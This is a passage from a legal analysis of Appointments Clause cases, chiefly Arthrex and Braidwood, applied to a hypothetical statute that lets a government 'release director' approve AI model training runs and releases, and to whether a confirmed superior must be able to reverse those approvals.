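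## Asking whether a confirmed officer can reverse the decision: United States v. Arthrex

In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), a Senate-confirmed superior had a great deal of power over patent judges' work. But neither that superior nor anyone else in the executive branch could reverse the judges' decisions, and five justices held that this violated the Constitution. A release director's superiors might likewise control the budget, the staff and the safety rules, but *Arthrex* suggests that these powers may not be enough if the superiors cannot reverse the director's decisions.

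### The patent on a knotless device

Arthrex, Inc. makes devices for orthopedic surgery. In 2015 it patented a device that reattaches soft tissue to bone without a knot, and it soon accused Smith & Nephew and a second company of infringing the patent. The two companies responded by asking the Patent and Trademark Office to reconsider the patent through inter partes review, a procedure Congress created in 2011. Anyone except the patent's owner may request a review. It works much like a civil trial and ends in a written decision on whether the invention was new and not obvious.

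A panel of three administrative patent judges on the Patent Trial and Appeal Board ruled that Arthrex's patent was invalid because an earlier patent application had already described the invention. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed all of the Board's more than 200 administrative patent judges. Because the Secretary heads a department, these appointments were valid if the judges were inferior officers.

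Patent owners had reason to look for an objection to the Board. In *The Strength of a Giant*, Anderson (2023) counts 395 final decisions by the Board in the year to September 2021. The panel found every challenged claim unpatentable in 235 of them. One chief judge of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, called the Board a "patent death squad".

Arthrex appealed to the Federal Circuit and argued for the first time that the patent judges were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed. The court allowed the late argument because the Board could not have fixed the problem.

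### What the Director controlled

The President appoints the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office with the Senate's consent. The Director set the patent judges' pay and chose which of them sat on each case. The Director wrote the regulations for their proceedings, issued guidance on what deserves a patent, and decided which past rulings would bind later panels. The statute also let the Director decide whether to open a review, though the Director had delegated that decision to the Board by regulation.

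The Director could not overturn the Board's rulings. At least three Board members had to hear each review, and under the statute only the Board could grant a rehearing. The Director could sit on a panel as a member of the Board, but would have had only one of at least three votes. A losing party could appeal to the Federal Circuit but could not ask any higher officer in the executive branch to change the result.

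Once the appeals were over, the statute required the Director to issue a certificate cancelling or confirming the disputed parts of the patent. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, thought this meant that the Director alone took the final action. Chief Justice John Roberts answered for the majority that the duty was ministerial, meaning that it left the Director no choice. The judges had already determined the certificate's contents, so in his view the chain of command ran from them to the Director. A Director who disagreed with a panel would still have had to sign a certificate cancelling a patent that the office had granted.

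### Why indirect influence made matters worse

Roberts compared the patent judges with the military judges in *Edmond*. The Director's general oversight resembled the Judge Advocate General's, but the patent system had no equivalent of the higher military court that could reverse the military judges' decisions. Roberts called the Director "the boss, except when it comes to the one thing" that made the patent judges officers, their power to decide whether a patent was valid.

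The government argued that a determined Director could still get the result he wanted. He could refuse to open a review, or assign it to judges who shared his views. If he heard that an unwelcome ruling was coming, he could cancel the review before the panel issued it. After a ruling, he could add friendlier judges to the panel and have it rehear the case, or convene a new panel of himself and two other officials. Walker and Wasserman (2019), in *The New World of Agency Adjudication*, reported that the Director had in fact ordered rehearings and stacked the Board with like-minded judges. They regarded these as second-best methods of control that also raised constitutional questions.

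Roberts objected to steering rulings through the choice of judges: "That is not the solution. It is the problem." A Director who openly reverses a ruling has to answer for it, but one who picks three judges because they will rule as the Director would can point to their signatures and deny having decided anything. The losing company then gets neither an impartial decision from experts nor an open decision by a politically accountable official, and the public cannot tell whom to blame.

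The judges' superiors also could not reverse a bad ruling by punishing the judges who made it. The Director could keep a judge off future panels, but the ruling would stand. The Secretary could dismiss a judge only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", so the majority did not think the threat of dismissal gave the Secretary meaningful control over the judges.

The majority also rejected appeal to the Federal Circuit as a substitute, even though the Director could appear there and disown the Board's ruling. Patent judges exercise executive power, for which the President is responsible, and the President does not supervise the federal courts. Judge Moore (2019), writing for the Federal Circuit in *Arthrex, Inc. v. Smith & Nephew, Inc.*, had also pointed out that only the parties could appeal, so if neither did, the Director had to carry out a ruling that he might think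 wrong.

Roberts found support in history. As Treasury Secretary in 1792, Alexander Hamilton told customs officials that the power to superintend them implied a right "to judge and direct". In *Barnard v. Ashley* (1856), the Court held that the head of the federal land office could review his subordinates' decisions, though no statute expressly gave him that power. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies operate, has always authorized agency heads to review their hearing officers' decisions. The government conceded at oral argument that such review was the norm.

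Two boards that settle disputes over government contracts are exceptions to the norm. As with the patent board, agency heads appoint their members and appeals go straight to the Federal Circuit. Roberts observed that Congress had created both only in 2006, too recently to establish a tradition, and he did not decide whether they were valid.

The majority held that only a validly appointed principal officer could make a "final decision binding the Executive Branch in the proceeding before us". It declined to say whether the patent judges were principal officers with the wrong kind of appointment or inferior officers with too much power, because it thought both descriptions fit the same violation. The second description is more useful to a drafter, because if the problem is too much power, Congress can reduce that power without changing how the officers are appointed.

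### Two ways to repair the statute

The Federal Circuit had also found a violation, in 2019, but it repaired the statute differently. Moore drew on *Edmond* to ask whether a confirmed officer can review the official's decisions, supervise the official's work, and remove the official. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Preserves Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2021), the Director's supervision counted toward inferior rank, but the lack of review and the limits on dismissal counted against it, so the court held that the judges were principal officers. It then struck out their job protection so that the Secretary could dismiss them at will, which it reasoned made them inferior officers from then on. Because the old panel had ruled while the violation existed, the court ordered a new hearing for Arthrex before different judges.

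Arthrex, Smith & Nephew and the government all asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, and it refused. In the Federal Circuit's *Polaris Innovations Limited v. Kingston Technology Co. Inc.* (2020), Judge Hughes followed the ruling only because it was binding. He thought the Director's existing controls already made the patent judges inferior officers. If they didn't, he had "grave doubts" about the remedy, because patent judges and their predecessors had had job protection for more than three decades, and nothing suggested that Congress would have given it up.

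The Supreme Court left the judges' job protection in place and instead stopped courts from enforcing the rule on rehearings against the Director. The Director could now, acting alone, review and replace any of the Board's final decisions in these proceedings. Roberts thought this fitted the office better, since Congress had already given the Director all of the agency's powers and duties, and the office's trademark board worked the same way. He left open whether making the judges removable at will would also have solved the problem.

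Different majorities found the violation and chose the remedy. Justices Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined Roberts in finding a violation, by five votes to four. Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan saw no violation but agreed that review by the Director would cure one if it existed. SCOTUSblog's *Justices Scale Back “Unreviewable Authority” of Administrative Patent Judges* (2021) reported a vote of seven to two for this remedy, with Gorsuch and Thomas opposed.

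Gorsuch would have set aside the ruling against Arthrex and left the redesign to Congress. He noted that Congress could have required Senate confirmation for the judges and let the President review their decisions directly, or returned the power to cancel patents to the courts. He thought the only certain thing about the 2011 law was that Congress had rejected the kind of review the Court was now adding, and he compared guessing at the wishes of a past Congress to holding a séance. His complaint suggests that Congress could avoid such guessing in a takeover statute by including a fallback clause that specifies which provision gives way if a court finds a violation.

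The Federal Circuit had ordered a new hearing for Arthrex. The Supreme Court also ruled for Arthrex, but it only sent the case to the Acting Director to decide whether to rehear it. The Court reasoned that the earlier hearing did not have to be repeated because the Secretary's appointees had been entitled to hear the case, though not to make the final decision. Thomas thought even this remedy was too generous because Arthrex had never asked the Director for a review, and he wrote that the Constitution does not let courts hand out "participation trophies".

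### The case against the rule

The dissent by Thomas (2021) in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* begins with the organizational chart, which had about 250 patent judges at the bottom, below both the Director and the Secretary of Commerce. Thomas argued that an official with two superiors below the President is inferior in any ordinary sense of the word. He also complained that the Court had never before struck down an appointment that Congress gave to a department head.

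Thomas also thought the patent judges qualified as inferior officers under *Edmond*. In *Edmond*, the Judge Advocate General could not try to influence a particular case, whereas the Director could choose which patent judges heard a case and whether it was heard at all. The higher military court had to accept many of the facts found by the judges below, yet the Court still held that those judges were inferior officers. Thomas read *Edmond* as considering all the means of supervision together, and he thought the majority had disregarded most of them.

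Roberts replied that the Court in *Edmond* had said that having higher-ranked officials was not enough to make someone an inferior officer. He thought unchecked power was more worrying when an officer far below the President held it. Each side is partly right, since the Court in *Edmond* stressed the power to reverse decisions but did not say that this power alone settled the case.

Thomas drew his historical examples from early patent law. Under a 1793 statute, when two people sought a patent for the same invention, three arbitrators settled the dispute and their decision was final. From 1836, three examiners appointed by the Secretary of State could hear a disappointed applicant's appeal and reverse the Commissioner of Patents, a confirmed officer. Roberts answered that the arbitrators and examiners had come together to settle a single matter and perhaps held no office, while the modern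 patent judges had permanent posts. A release director also has a permanent post, so these examples would help the government very little. They might help more if Congress set up a panel to decide on one model and then disband.

Thomas then asked where the rule would stop. He asked whether, without a confirmed officer's approval, a prosecutor could still offer a plea deal or an FBI agent could still use deadly force against a suspect who threatened someone's life. He also asked whether the appointment of an officer with mostly ordinary duties and a few involving final decisions would be valid four days a week and invalid on the fifth.

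The majority answered by limiting its holding in two ways. It observed that many decisions by inferior officers "do not bind the Executive Branch to exercise executive power in a particular manner". It also wrote that "we do not address supervision outside the context of adjudication". The adjudication in this case was the deciding of disputes over private parties' patent rights. The majority did not claim to set an exclusive test for distinguishing principal officers from inferior ones. The section on the remedy is even narrower. It concerns only inter partes review, not the Board's other work, such as appeals over new patent applications.

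These limits answer Thomas's examples but don't explain very well where the line belongs. Duffy and Mascott (2022), in *Executive Decisions After Arthrex*, call the restriction to adjudication "curious". As they see it, the Constitution now requires a principal officer to supervise certain patent rulings, but not decisions about whom to investigate and prosecute, which are closer to the core of executive power. They suspect the restriction may not last.

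Justice Stephen Breyer objected more broadly. The Clause lets Congress assign the appointment of inferior officers "as they think proper", and he took those words to mean that courts should give Congress some leeway in designing the offices. He thought Congress had good reasons for its design here, because patents are technical, their judges need expertise, and politics should not affect whether a particular patent survives. The Director still controlled policy through rules and guidance, which the judges applied to individual cases. Congress had also considered the Constitution, since it had amended the law to correct defects in how earlier patent judges were appointed.

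Breyer cited *Wiener v. United States* (1958) as precedent. The President had dismissed a member of the War Claims Commission because he wanted his own people on it. The Court unanimously ruled against the dismissal because Congress had wanted the commission to decide each claim on its merits, free from outside pressure. Breyer added that judges cannot easily foresee what tasks new technology will require of government, and that Congress and the executive branch know more than judges do about supervising the people who carry out those tasks.

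His argument is the best one for an independent release director. Congress might want a specialist to judge whether a model is dangerous without worrying about an Administrator who has promised the White House a launch date. The majority replied that the patent judges' independence was partly an illusion, because a Director could choose the panel. Gorsuch doubted their independence for another reason, repeating a story from one of the briefs about a lawyer who left a large technology company to become a patent judge, heard dozens of its cases, and then went back to work for it. In those cases the company had succeeded 96 percent of the time in cancelling patents that threatened its interests. A release director who came from the AI industry and hoped to return to it might be influenced by the industry, even if independent of the Administrator.

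Some scholars share Breyer's concern. In *The Not-So-Standard Model*, Eisenberg and Mendelson (2023) argue that no single form of review suits every kind of adjudication, and that Congress and the President are better placed than the Court to learn from experience and revise agencies. They also warn that an agency head who can decide individual cases may be tempted to make policy through those decisions instead of through rules, on which more people could comment. In *Limiting Agency Head Review in the Design of Administrative Adjudication*, they say that requiring unconstrained review by agency heads across the government would take *Arthrex* too far.

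Anderson goes further and calls *Arthrex* a rigid bright-line rule that overruled earlier cases without saying so. That probably overstates it, given how carefully the majority limited its holding. The American Constitution Society's *Arthrex and Collins* more accurately describes the application of the Court's recent decisions to other agencies as "very much up in the air".

Eisenberg and Mendelson's warning about policymaking also applies to model approvals. An Administrator who reverses one approval but lets a similar one stand may be changing how much risk the government accepts without telling anyone. Congress could require written reasons for each reversal, which would make such a change harder to hide while leaving the Administrator free to disagree with the director.

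### Rewriting the release director's statute

Suppose Congress is worried about political pressure to release models early, and makes the release director's approval of a training run or release "final and not subject to review." The Administrator would then be in much the same position as the Patent Office Director before *Arthrex*. The Administrator could write the safety rules, assign the testers and perhaps decide which models the release director considers, but could not stop a training run or release that the release director had approved.

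If *Arthrex* applies to such approvals, this provision is unconstitutional because it lets an inferior officer make a decision that no confirmed officer can reverse. The hospital could win even if it conceded that the director was an excellent choice and that the secretary had signed the appointment letter correctly.

Congress could repair the provision by rewriting it to say, "The Administrator may review any approval by the release director and may affirm, change or reverse it." The director's appointment would then be valid without a Senate vote, and the same director could keep doing the same work. The Administrator would not have to review every approval, because the Court said that the Patent Office Director need not review every decision so long as he had the discretion to do so. This helps to defend the Administrator who signs sixty recommendations in a row.

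Deleting "final and not subject to review" without adding anything might be enough, depending on the rest of the statute. In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court could set aside the rule on rehearings and still find a power of review, because other provisions gave all of the Patent Office's powers to its Director. Deletion would probably work if the takeover statute gives the AI agency's powers to the Administrator in the same way. But if the statute gives the power of approval directly to the release director, deletion might leave nobody with clear authority to reverse an approval. The government could then cite *Barnard* to argue that a power to supervise includes a power to review, but Congress can avoid that argument by adding the sentence.

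*Barnard* would be less help with the earlier sample sentence. Congress had said nothing about review in *Barnard*, whereas the sample sentence lists the approvals that the Administrator may reverse and leaves out internal deployment.

Some arrangements look like review but probably would not satisfy Arthrex. Congress might have a committee of three, including the Administrator, approve releases by majority vote. Two engineers on the committee could then outvote the Administrator, who would have no power to reverse them. The Federal Circuit considered a similar arrangement and concluded that when the Patent Office's Director sat on a panel, he was serving as a member of the Board and not supervising it. Or Congress might make the director's approvals final but let the Administrator transfer a file to a more agreeable official before anyone signs. That resembles the panel stacking that Roberts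 condemned, and the public would have the same difficulty working out who had decided.

Even if the hospital won, it might gain as little as Arthrex did. A court that followed the Supreme Court's remedy would send the approval to the Administrator, who could read the file and leave it in place. If the agency had already published the weights, even a reversal would come too late.

The government could also distinguish *Arthrex* on two grounds. The secretary can dismiss the release director at will, while the patent judges had job protection. And the director decides whether the government should release its own model, which does not look much like deciding whether a company may keep its patent.

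## Weighing removal against review, and whether the rule covers model approvals

*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) is relevant to both grounds. The officials in that case had no protection from removal, and they rated medical services rather than judging disputes.

### A panel that decided what insurers must cover

The Department of Health and Human Services created the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force in 1984 to advise on screenings and other preventive care. Its volunteer members are doctors and researchers who serve four-year terms. They choose a service to study, review the evidence, publish a draft, take public comments and vote on a grade. An A means they are highly certain of a substantial benefit, and a B means they are at least moderately certain of a moderate one.

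Under the Affordable Care Act, most health insurers must cover any service graded A or B at no cost to the patient. Joondeph, in *The Braidwood decision and HHS*, counted 53 services with these grades in July 2025, from mammograms to eye medication for newborns. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must set a waiting period of at least a year between the grade and the duty to cover. The Act also requires the members to be independent in their work and, as far as practicable, shielded from political pressure.

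The challengers objected to several services, including PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV infection. Braidwood won a separate religious-freedom claim, which allowed it to leave certain HIV-prevention drugs out of its plan. The government did not appeal that ruling, so it remained in force after Braidwood lost in the Supreme Court.

Both lower courts accepted that the Secretary could dismiss the Task Force's members at will, but still held that they were principal officers. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reasoned that the members could not be free of political pressure if a political appointee supervised their recommendations. On that reading, the Secretary could fire the members but not overrule them. Under the sample sentence, the release director's superiors are in a similar position when the director approves an internal deployment.

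### The Secretary's two controls

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for six members of the Supreme Court, found that the Secretary could both dismiss the members and block their recommendations.

He began with removal, writing that an officer whom a principal officer can remove at will "typically qualifies as an inferior officer", because people who want to keep their jobs obey whoever can dismiss them. He also relied on history. The First Congress let department heads employ their chief clerks as they saw fit, and in 1839 the Court classed such clerks as inferior officers. Braidwood could not name any principal officer in the executive branch whom someone other than the President could remove at will.

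The waiting period let the Secretary use dismissal to stop a particular recommendation. A Secretary who disliked a grade could ask the Task Force to withdraw it, dismiss the members who refused, appoint others and ask again. Kavanaugh thought a year gave the Secretary "plenty of time" to do this before insurers had to provide coverage.

The Secretary could also block a recommendation directly. One statute placed the Public Health Service, which the majority took to include the Task Force, under the Secretary's supervision and direction. A reorganization plan gave the Secretary all of the Service's functions, and the Affordable Care Act let the Secretary write regulations on coverage. These powers let the Secretary declare that a recommendation was not "in effect", or issue a regulation under which none would take effect without the Secretary's approval. The department already had a similar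 regulation for its vaccine committee, whose recommendations take effect only after the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them.

The majority did not say whether the Secretary's power to dismiss the officials at will would have been enough to make them inferior officers without the power to block their recommendations. It introduced the second power with the words "Regardless of whether" the first "suffices on its own". Joondeph says that the Court "stopped just short" of holding that it does, and the Congressional Research Service's guide to the Clause, updated in May 2026, also treats the question as open. The reversal of the Fifth Circuit doesn't answer it either. In the majority's view, that court had misread the statutes and the Secretary could in fact block recommendations, so the justices never had to decide the rank of officials whom a Secretary can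 fire but not overrule.

Before the lawsuit, these controls had mostly gone unused. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025) found no public report that anyone had removed a Task Force member, and coverage had generally begun a year after each recommendation. The majority looked at what the Secretary had legal power to do, which helps a new AI agency that has no record of supervision to show a court.

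The word "independent" did not give the members job protection either. Kavanaugh took it to mean that they should not act for the universities, hospitals and professional associations they came from. Even if it also meant independence from politics, he thought it would protect only how the members formed their recommendations, and the Secretary could still block the result. Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit an appointing officer's power to dismiss.

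Piatt (2026), in *Does Braidwood Treat Independent Agencies Like a Major Question?*, compares this demand with the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to exercise powers of vast economic and political significance. He expects courts to use *Braidwood* to bring supposedly independent agencies under presidential control by interpreting their statutes, without having to strike any down. If he is right, a statute that calls the release director "independent" and says nothing more would not protect the director from dismissal, which would help the government against the hospital.

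### The dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, thought the Secretary had neither form of control. The power to dismiss follows from the power to appoint, and he found no statute that let the Secretary appoint the Task Force. He also thought the Task Force was outside the Public Health Service, so the statutes on supervision did not cover it. He read the waiting period as letting the Secretary decide when insurers must comply, but not what they must cover. He noted that the government had told the trial court that the Task Force was an independent body. In his view, its members answered only to the President, who would have to appoint them with the Senate's consent.

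Thomas disagreed with the majority's reading of the health statutes, but he agreed that the Court's precedents require judges to ask whether a superior can remove the officers at will and whether a superior can review or command their actions. All nine justices therefore asked the same two questions, and a court hearing the hospital's suit would very probably start with them too.

Berry and Brandt (2025), in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, side with Thomas. They rely on *United States v. Smith* (1888), in which the government accused a customs clerk of taking public money and pieced together several statutes to argue that the Treasury Secretary had power to appoint the clerk. The Court rejected this argument. Berry and Brandt find it strange that the *Braidwood* majority never cited *Smith*, since the Court had asked the parties to write about it. They prefer the approach in *United States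 v. Janssen* (2014), where the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces held that general statutes letting the Secretary of Defense employ staff did not authorize the appointment of a civilian appellate judge.

*Janssen* shows the risk of appointing a release director under a department's general hiring power. If a court found that no statute let the secretary appoint the director, the appointment would be void. The secretary would also lose the implied power to dismiss the director, which is one of the two controls the government needs to prove.

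### Accountants and royalty judges

Two earlier cases show how much weight courts have given to dismissal. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) involved a five-member board created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a package of accounting reforms. The Securities and Exchange Commission appointed the members but could dismiss them only for cause. The Supreme Court held that this protection was unconstitutional and removed it from the statute. Because the Commission could then remove the members at will, the Court had "no hesitation in concluding" that they were inferior officers.

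According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay on *Braidwood*, the Commission could also approve and alter the Board's rules and sanctions. But it could not make the Board start an investigation, and the Board could take significant enforcement steps largely on its own. The case therefore shows that a superior who can dismiss officers at will need not control everything they do, though it doesn't show that the power to dismiss them would have been enough by itself.

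*Intercollegiate Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Copyright Royalty Board* comes closer to showing that. The Librarian of Congress appoints three Copyright Royalty Judges, who set the fees that internet radio stations pay for music when the stations and copyright owners cannot agree. An association of school and college stations challenged a $500 annual fee per station, arguing that the judges were principal officers. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed in an opinion by Judge Williams (2012).

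The Librarian, whom the Senate confirms, approved the royalty judges' procedural rules, and the Register of Copyrights, who works under the Librarian, corrected their legal errors. Neither could change a rate. Under one provision, rates were supposed to make creative works widely available, give both sides a fair return, reflect what each had contributed and avoid disrupting the industry. Many different rates could meet these goals, so the power to correct legal errors left the judges free to choose among them. The Librarian could dismiss the judges only for misconduct or neglect of duty. The D.C. Circuit (2015) later summarized the ruling, saying the judges had "sufficient authority and independence" to be principal officers.

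To cure the violation, Williams struck the limits on dismissal and left the rest of the statute alone. He was "confident" that the judges would then be inferior officers, even though the executive branch still could not change a rate. He also set aside the rates the judges had fixed while the violation existed.

This is the government's best precedent for a release director whom the secretary can dismiss but whose approvals nobody can reverse. Kavanaugh cited it in *Braidwood* for the idea that the power to dismiss at will often includes the power to supervise and direct. But in *Arthrex* the Supreme Court left open whether the same remedy would have worked for the patent judges.

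### Four kinds of release director

The table sorts these cases by whether a superior could dismiss the officials at will and whether a superior could reverse their decisions. It also includes, for each combination, a release director whom the secretary has appointed without a Senate vote.

| | A superior can dismiss the official at will | The law protects the official from dismissal |
|---|---|---|
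| A superior can reverse the decision | *Edmond*; *Braidwood*; *Free Enterprise Fund* after its cure, for rules and sanctions. The release director is inferior. This is firm. | *Arthrex* after its cure. The release director is probably inferior. This is firm for officials who decide cases and less so for others. |
| No superior can reverse the decision | *Intercollegiate* after its cure, for royalty rates; *Free Enterprise Fund* after its cure, for some enforcement steps. The release director may well be inferior, but the Supreme Court has not decided the point. | *Arthrex* and *Intercollegiate* before their cures. The appointment is very probably invalid. |

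In the hospital's case, the secretary can dismiss the director, and the sample sentence lets the Administrator reverse a release. As in *Edmond*, it doesn't matter that these two powers belong to different people. If Congress has authorized the secretary to make the appointment, the hospital should lose.

Congress could instead protect the director from dismissal but let the Administrator reverse any approval. *Braidwood* describes the patent judges as inferior officers on similar facts, and says that an "adjudicative officer" whose decisions a superior can review may be inferior even without being removable at will. A court would have to extend that statement to an official who approves models, and it probably would, because the Administrator, a confirmed officer, could still reverse any approval. The protection from dismissal is more vulnerable, since the Supreme Court stressed the President's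 power to remove executive officers in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). But if a court struck down the protection, the director would be removable at will and still reviewable, so the appointment would be easier to defend than before.

The hard case is the director whom the secretary can dismiss but nobody can overrule. The government would quote "typically qualifies" and cite *Intercollegiate*. The hospital would answer that *Arthrex* treated the power to make a final decision as the mark of a principal officer. It could also cite the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, which said before *Braidwood* that officers with unreviewable authority are principal officers, without considering whether anyone could dismiss them. The Congressional Research Service gave the hospital some support in July 2025, when it read the Court's cases as requiring "at a minimum" that a principal officer be able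 to review decisions involving significant authority. *Braidwood* probably favors the government, because Kavanaugh emphasized dismissal so heavily. A drafter still has no good reason to take the risk, because one added sentence would give the Administrator a power of review.

If nobody can dismiss the director at will or reverse an approval, the government has little basis for arguing that the director is an inferior officer. It could point to the Administrator's control over budgets, staff and safety rules, but general supervision was not enough to make the appointments valid in *Arthrex* or *Intercollegiate*.

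An official can also occupy different positions in the table for different decisions. Under the sample sentence, the Administrator can reverse the director's approval of a release but perhaps not of an internal deployment. The hospital was injured by a release, but it might still try to challenge the director's rank based on the power over internal deployment. It would cite *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), which Williams read as requiring courts to consider all of an official's powers when they measure the official's authority, including those that never affected the person suing. The government would reply that *Freytag* was about whether someone is an officer at all, and that the Court in *Arthrex* limited its holding and remedy to one kind of proceeding. The government's reply seems better, but the dispute is another reason to make the power of review cover every decision in the inventory.

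### Switches or a sliding scale

The table treats each control as either present or absent. The *Harvard Law Review* essay asks whether that is right. A court might check only whether each of the two controls is fully present, or it might use a sliding scale, so that a strong power of dismissal makes up for a weak power of review.

The essay finds support both for treating removal and review as all-or-nothing and for treating them as matters of degree. The remedy in *Arthrex* left the Patent Office's Director completely free to replace a ruling, which suggests that a power of review must be complete to count. But *Braidwood* called the Secretary's powers "mutually reinforcing", and the *Edmond* judges were inferior officers even though the higher court mostly had to accept their findings of fact. Limits on dismissal also vary in strength. According to the essay, the Supreme Court indicated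 in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that a statute allowing dismissal "for cause" gives a superior more room to dismiss an officer than one that requires inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The essay tentatively predicts that the present Court would choose the all-or-nothing approach, because it tends to prefer formal rules in administrative law.

Suppose Congress lets the Administrator reverse the release director only for a clear error in the safety tests, and lets the secretary dismiss the director only for cause. If courts weigh the two partial controls together, they might make the director an inferior officer. If each control counts only when it is complete, neither counts, and the appointment is invalid. Congress can avoid most of this risk by making at least one control complete, and the power of review is the safer choice.

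Before *Braidwood*, lower courts disagreed even about which controls over an officer to consider. The D.C. Circuit considered general oversight, whether the officer could be dismissed, and whether the officer's decisions were final, while the Third Circuit considered only finality. The essay argues that *Braidwood* has narrowed the test to whether a superior can dismiss the officer and reverse the officer's decisions. Its example is *Manis v. United States Department of Agriculture*, in which a federal trial judge in North Carolina had to decide whether the department's Judicial Officer was a principal or inferior officer. The judge discussed other forms of supervision but called the Secretary of Agriculture's powers to dismiss the officer and review his decisions "dispositive". The essay reports that, as of November 2025, no other known decision had applied this part of *Braidwood*.

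Appeals courts have discussed *Braidwood* without having to decide an officer's rank. The essay takes the Eleventh Circuit's summary of the case in *Walmart, Inc. v. Jean King* (2025) to mean that removal and review each count independently as controls. But Walmart accepted that the Justice Department's chief administrative law judge had a valid appointment and challenged only the judge's protection from dismissal. The same kind of protection is in dispute in the Federal Circuit in *Jackler v. Merit Systems Protection Board*. In a brief filed there in July 2026 supporting neither side, the Federal Circuit Bar Association (2026) wrote that review by a principal officer can preserve accountability, and that courts distinguish deciding cases from making policy. That distinction could protect hearing officers but not a release director, who decides how much risk the public should bear.

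### Does the rule reach beyond court-like rulings?

The Supreme Court said in *Arthrex* that it was not addressing supervision outside adjudication. A release director's work somewhat resembles adjudication because the director reads a file of evidence about one model and approves or rejects it. But there are no opposing parties, and nobody's legal rights are in dispute. The government would therefore want to limit *Arthrex* to patent judges and similar officials.

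*Braidwood* makes this harder. The Task Force's grades applied to insurers nationwide, much as a regulation would, and did not decide individual cases, yet the Court still asked whether the Secretary could review them. Kavanaugh did say that the power to make final decisions had taken on "particular importance" for officials who decide cases, and he compared the Task Force with hearing officers, who reach an independent first decision that a superior can later change. But he never suggested that review is irrelevant to other officials.

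The hospital can't rely heavily on *Braidwood*. The case establishes that an official outside adjudication is an inferior officer if she can be dismissed at will and her decisions can be reviewed. Because the Task Force's members won, the Court didn't need to decide whether such an official could still be an inferior officer if nobody could review her decisions. *Intercollegiate* helps the hospital somewhat more, because the D.C. Circuit counted the finality of decisions against inferior-officer status for royalty judges, who set prices for a whole industry. But those judges heard evidence from rival parties before they decided, as in adjudication.

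### Approvals that regulate no one

The government's best argument for a looser rule is that releasing a model doesn't require anybody to do anything. In the decided cases, officials upheld convictions, disciplined accountants, fixed royalties, cancelled a patent or made insurers pay for screenings. An agency that offers a model to the public is supplying a product, and people who don't want it can ignore it.

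Some language in the opinions supports this. In *Braidwood* the Court saw "less cause for concern" about supervision where the government "is not regulating private parties", though it was discussing the Task Force's refusals to give an A or B grade. In *Arthrex* it acknowledged that many decisions by inferior officers don't bind the executive branch to act in a particular way. The government could even argue that the release director is not an officer at all. The Congressional Research Service lists making rules, enforcing the law and deciding cases as recognized forms of significant authority, and notes that the Court has never decided whether awarding contracts or grants also qualifies. Supplying a model to customers looks more like contracting than any of the three recognized forms.

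The comparison with the Task Force's refusals is weak, though. When the Task Force declined to recommend a service, insurers were as free as before. When the release director approves a frontier model, strangers gain an ability they can use against the hospital, and the hospital can't protect itself by refusing to become a customer.

Releases also come with conditions. If the director decides which security firms get early access, or which uses will lead to a customer's account being closed, those rulings affect particular private parties and start to resemble regulation. The argument is most persuasive for a training run or an internal deployment, where the government is mainly managing its own property, and least persuasive for a restricted release that goes to one company but not its competitor.

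### Approvals that nobody can take back

The hospital would argue the opposite. The test in *Edmond* was whether officials could make a final decision "on behalf of the United States", and the test in *Arthrex* was whether a decision bound the executive branch. Neither test requires that the decision regulate a private person. Publishing a model's weights commits the United States more completely than cancelling a patent does, because no later official can reverse its effects. If decisions need supervision because they are final, publishing weights should need the most supervision.

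The opinions give only limited support to the idea that more serious decisions need higher-ranking officers. Williams did not decide whether the extent of an officer's authority, which the Court considered in *Morrison*, still mattered after *Edmond*, because the royalty judges had great authority by any measure. He quoted an earlier opinion by Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, that "billions of dollars and the fates of entire industries" could depend on their decisions. Sixteen years after writing that opinion, Kavanaugh called the Task Force's recommendations critically important to patients, doctors and insurers in *Braidwood*, but still held that its members were inferior officers. A court that follows him won't treat the release director as a principal officer just because frontier models are dangerous.

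The hospital's argument from irreversibility is stronger when it is about time. The *Braidwood* majority said repeatedly that the Secretary could stop recommendations before they took effect. Dismissing members could stop a recommendation only because the Secretary had a year to replace them and ask again.

For many of the release director's decisions, the secretary could do something similar afterward. If the director opens a dangerous model to customers, the secretary can dismiss the director the same day and appoint someone who will close the service the next. This also works for an internal deployment, even if the statute gives nobody else the power to reverse it, as long as a new director may undo the old one's approvals.

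It fails for weights that staff publish within an hour of the director's signature, because a new director would have nothing left to withdraw. The director would be in the safest position in the table, removable at will and subject to review, but in practice neither control could affect the decision.

No court has held that a superior must have time to act before a decision takes effect, and the government would say that *Braidwood* looked only at legal powers. But those powers included the power to stop a recommendation before it took effect, and Kavanaugh explained step by step how the Secretary could use the one-year delay to do so. A judge who took that explanation seriously would ask how long the Administrator had between the director's signature and publication. A year would be far too long for a model that a better one may replace within months. A few days might be enough if the Administrator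 knew that the decision was awaiting publication.

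## Choosing who holds the final word

A hold period is useful only if someone with the right kind of appointment can stop a release during it. In the hospital's case, Congress gave that power to a Senate-confirmed Administrator. It could instead have chosen the secretary, a board, a chief executive hired by the board, the President, a White House adviser, or an official who already had another job. Careful drafting could make most of these choices lawful. They differ in how long the office may stay vacant, how much its holder is likely to know about models, and whether voters can tell whom to blame.

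### A confirmed Administrator

Giving the final word to a Senate-confirmed Administrator is the easiest design to defend, because the appointment is valid whether a court considers the Administrator a principal or an inferior officer. Placing the agency inside a department doesn't weaken that defense. In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court let the Director of the Patent Office have the final word, even though the office is part of the Department of Commerce.

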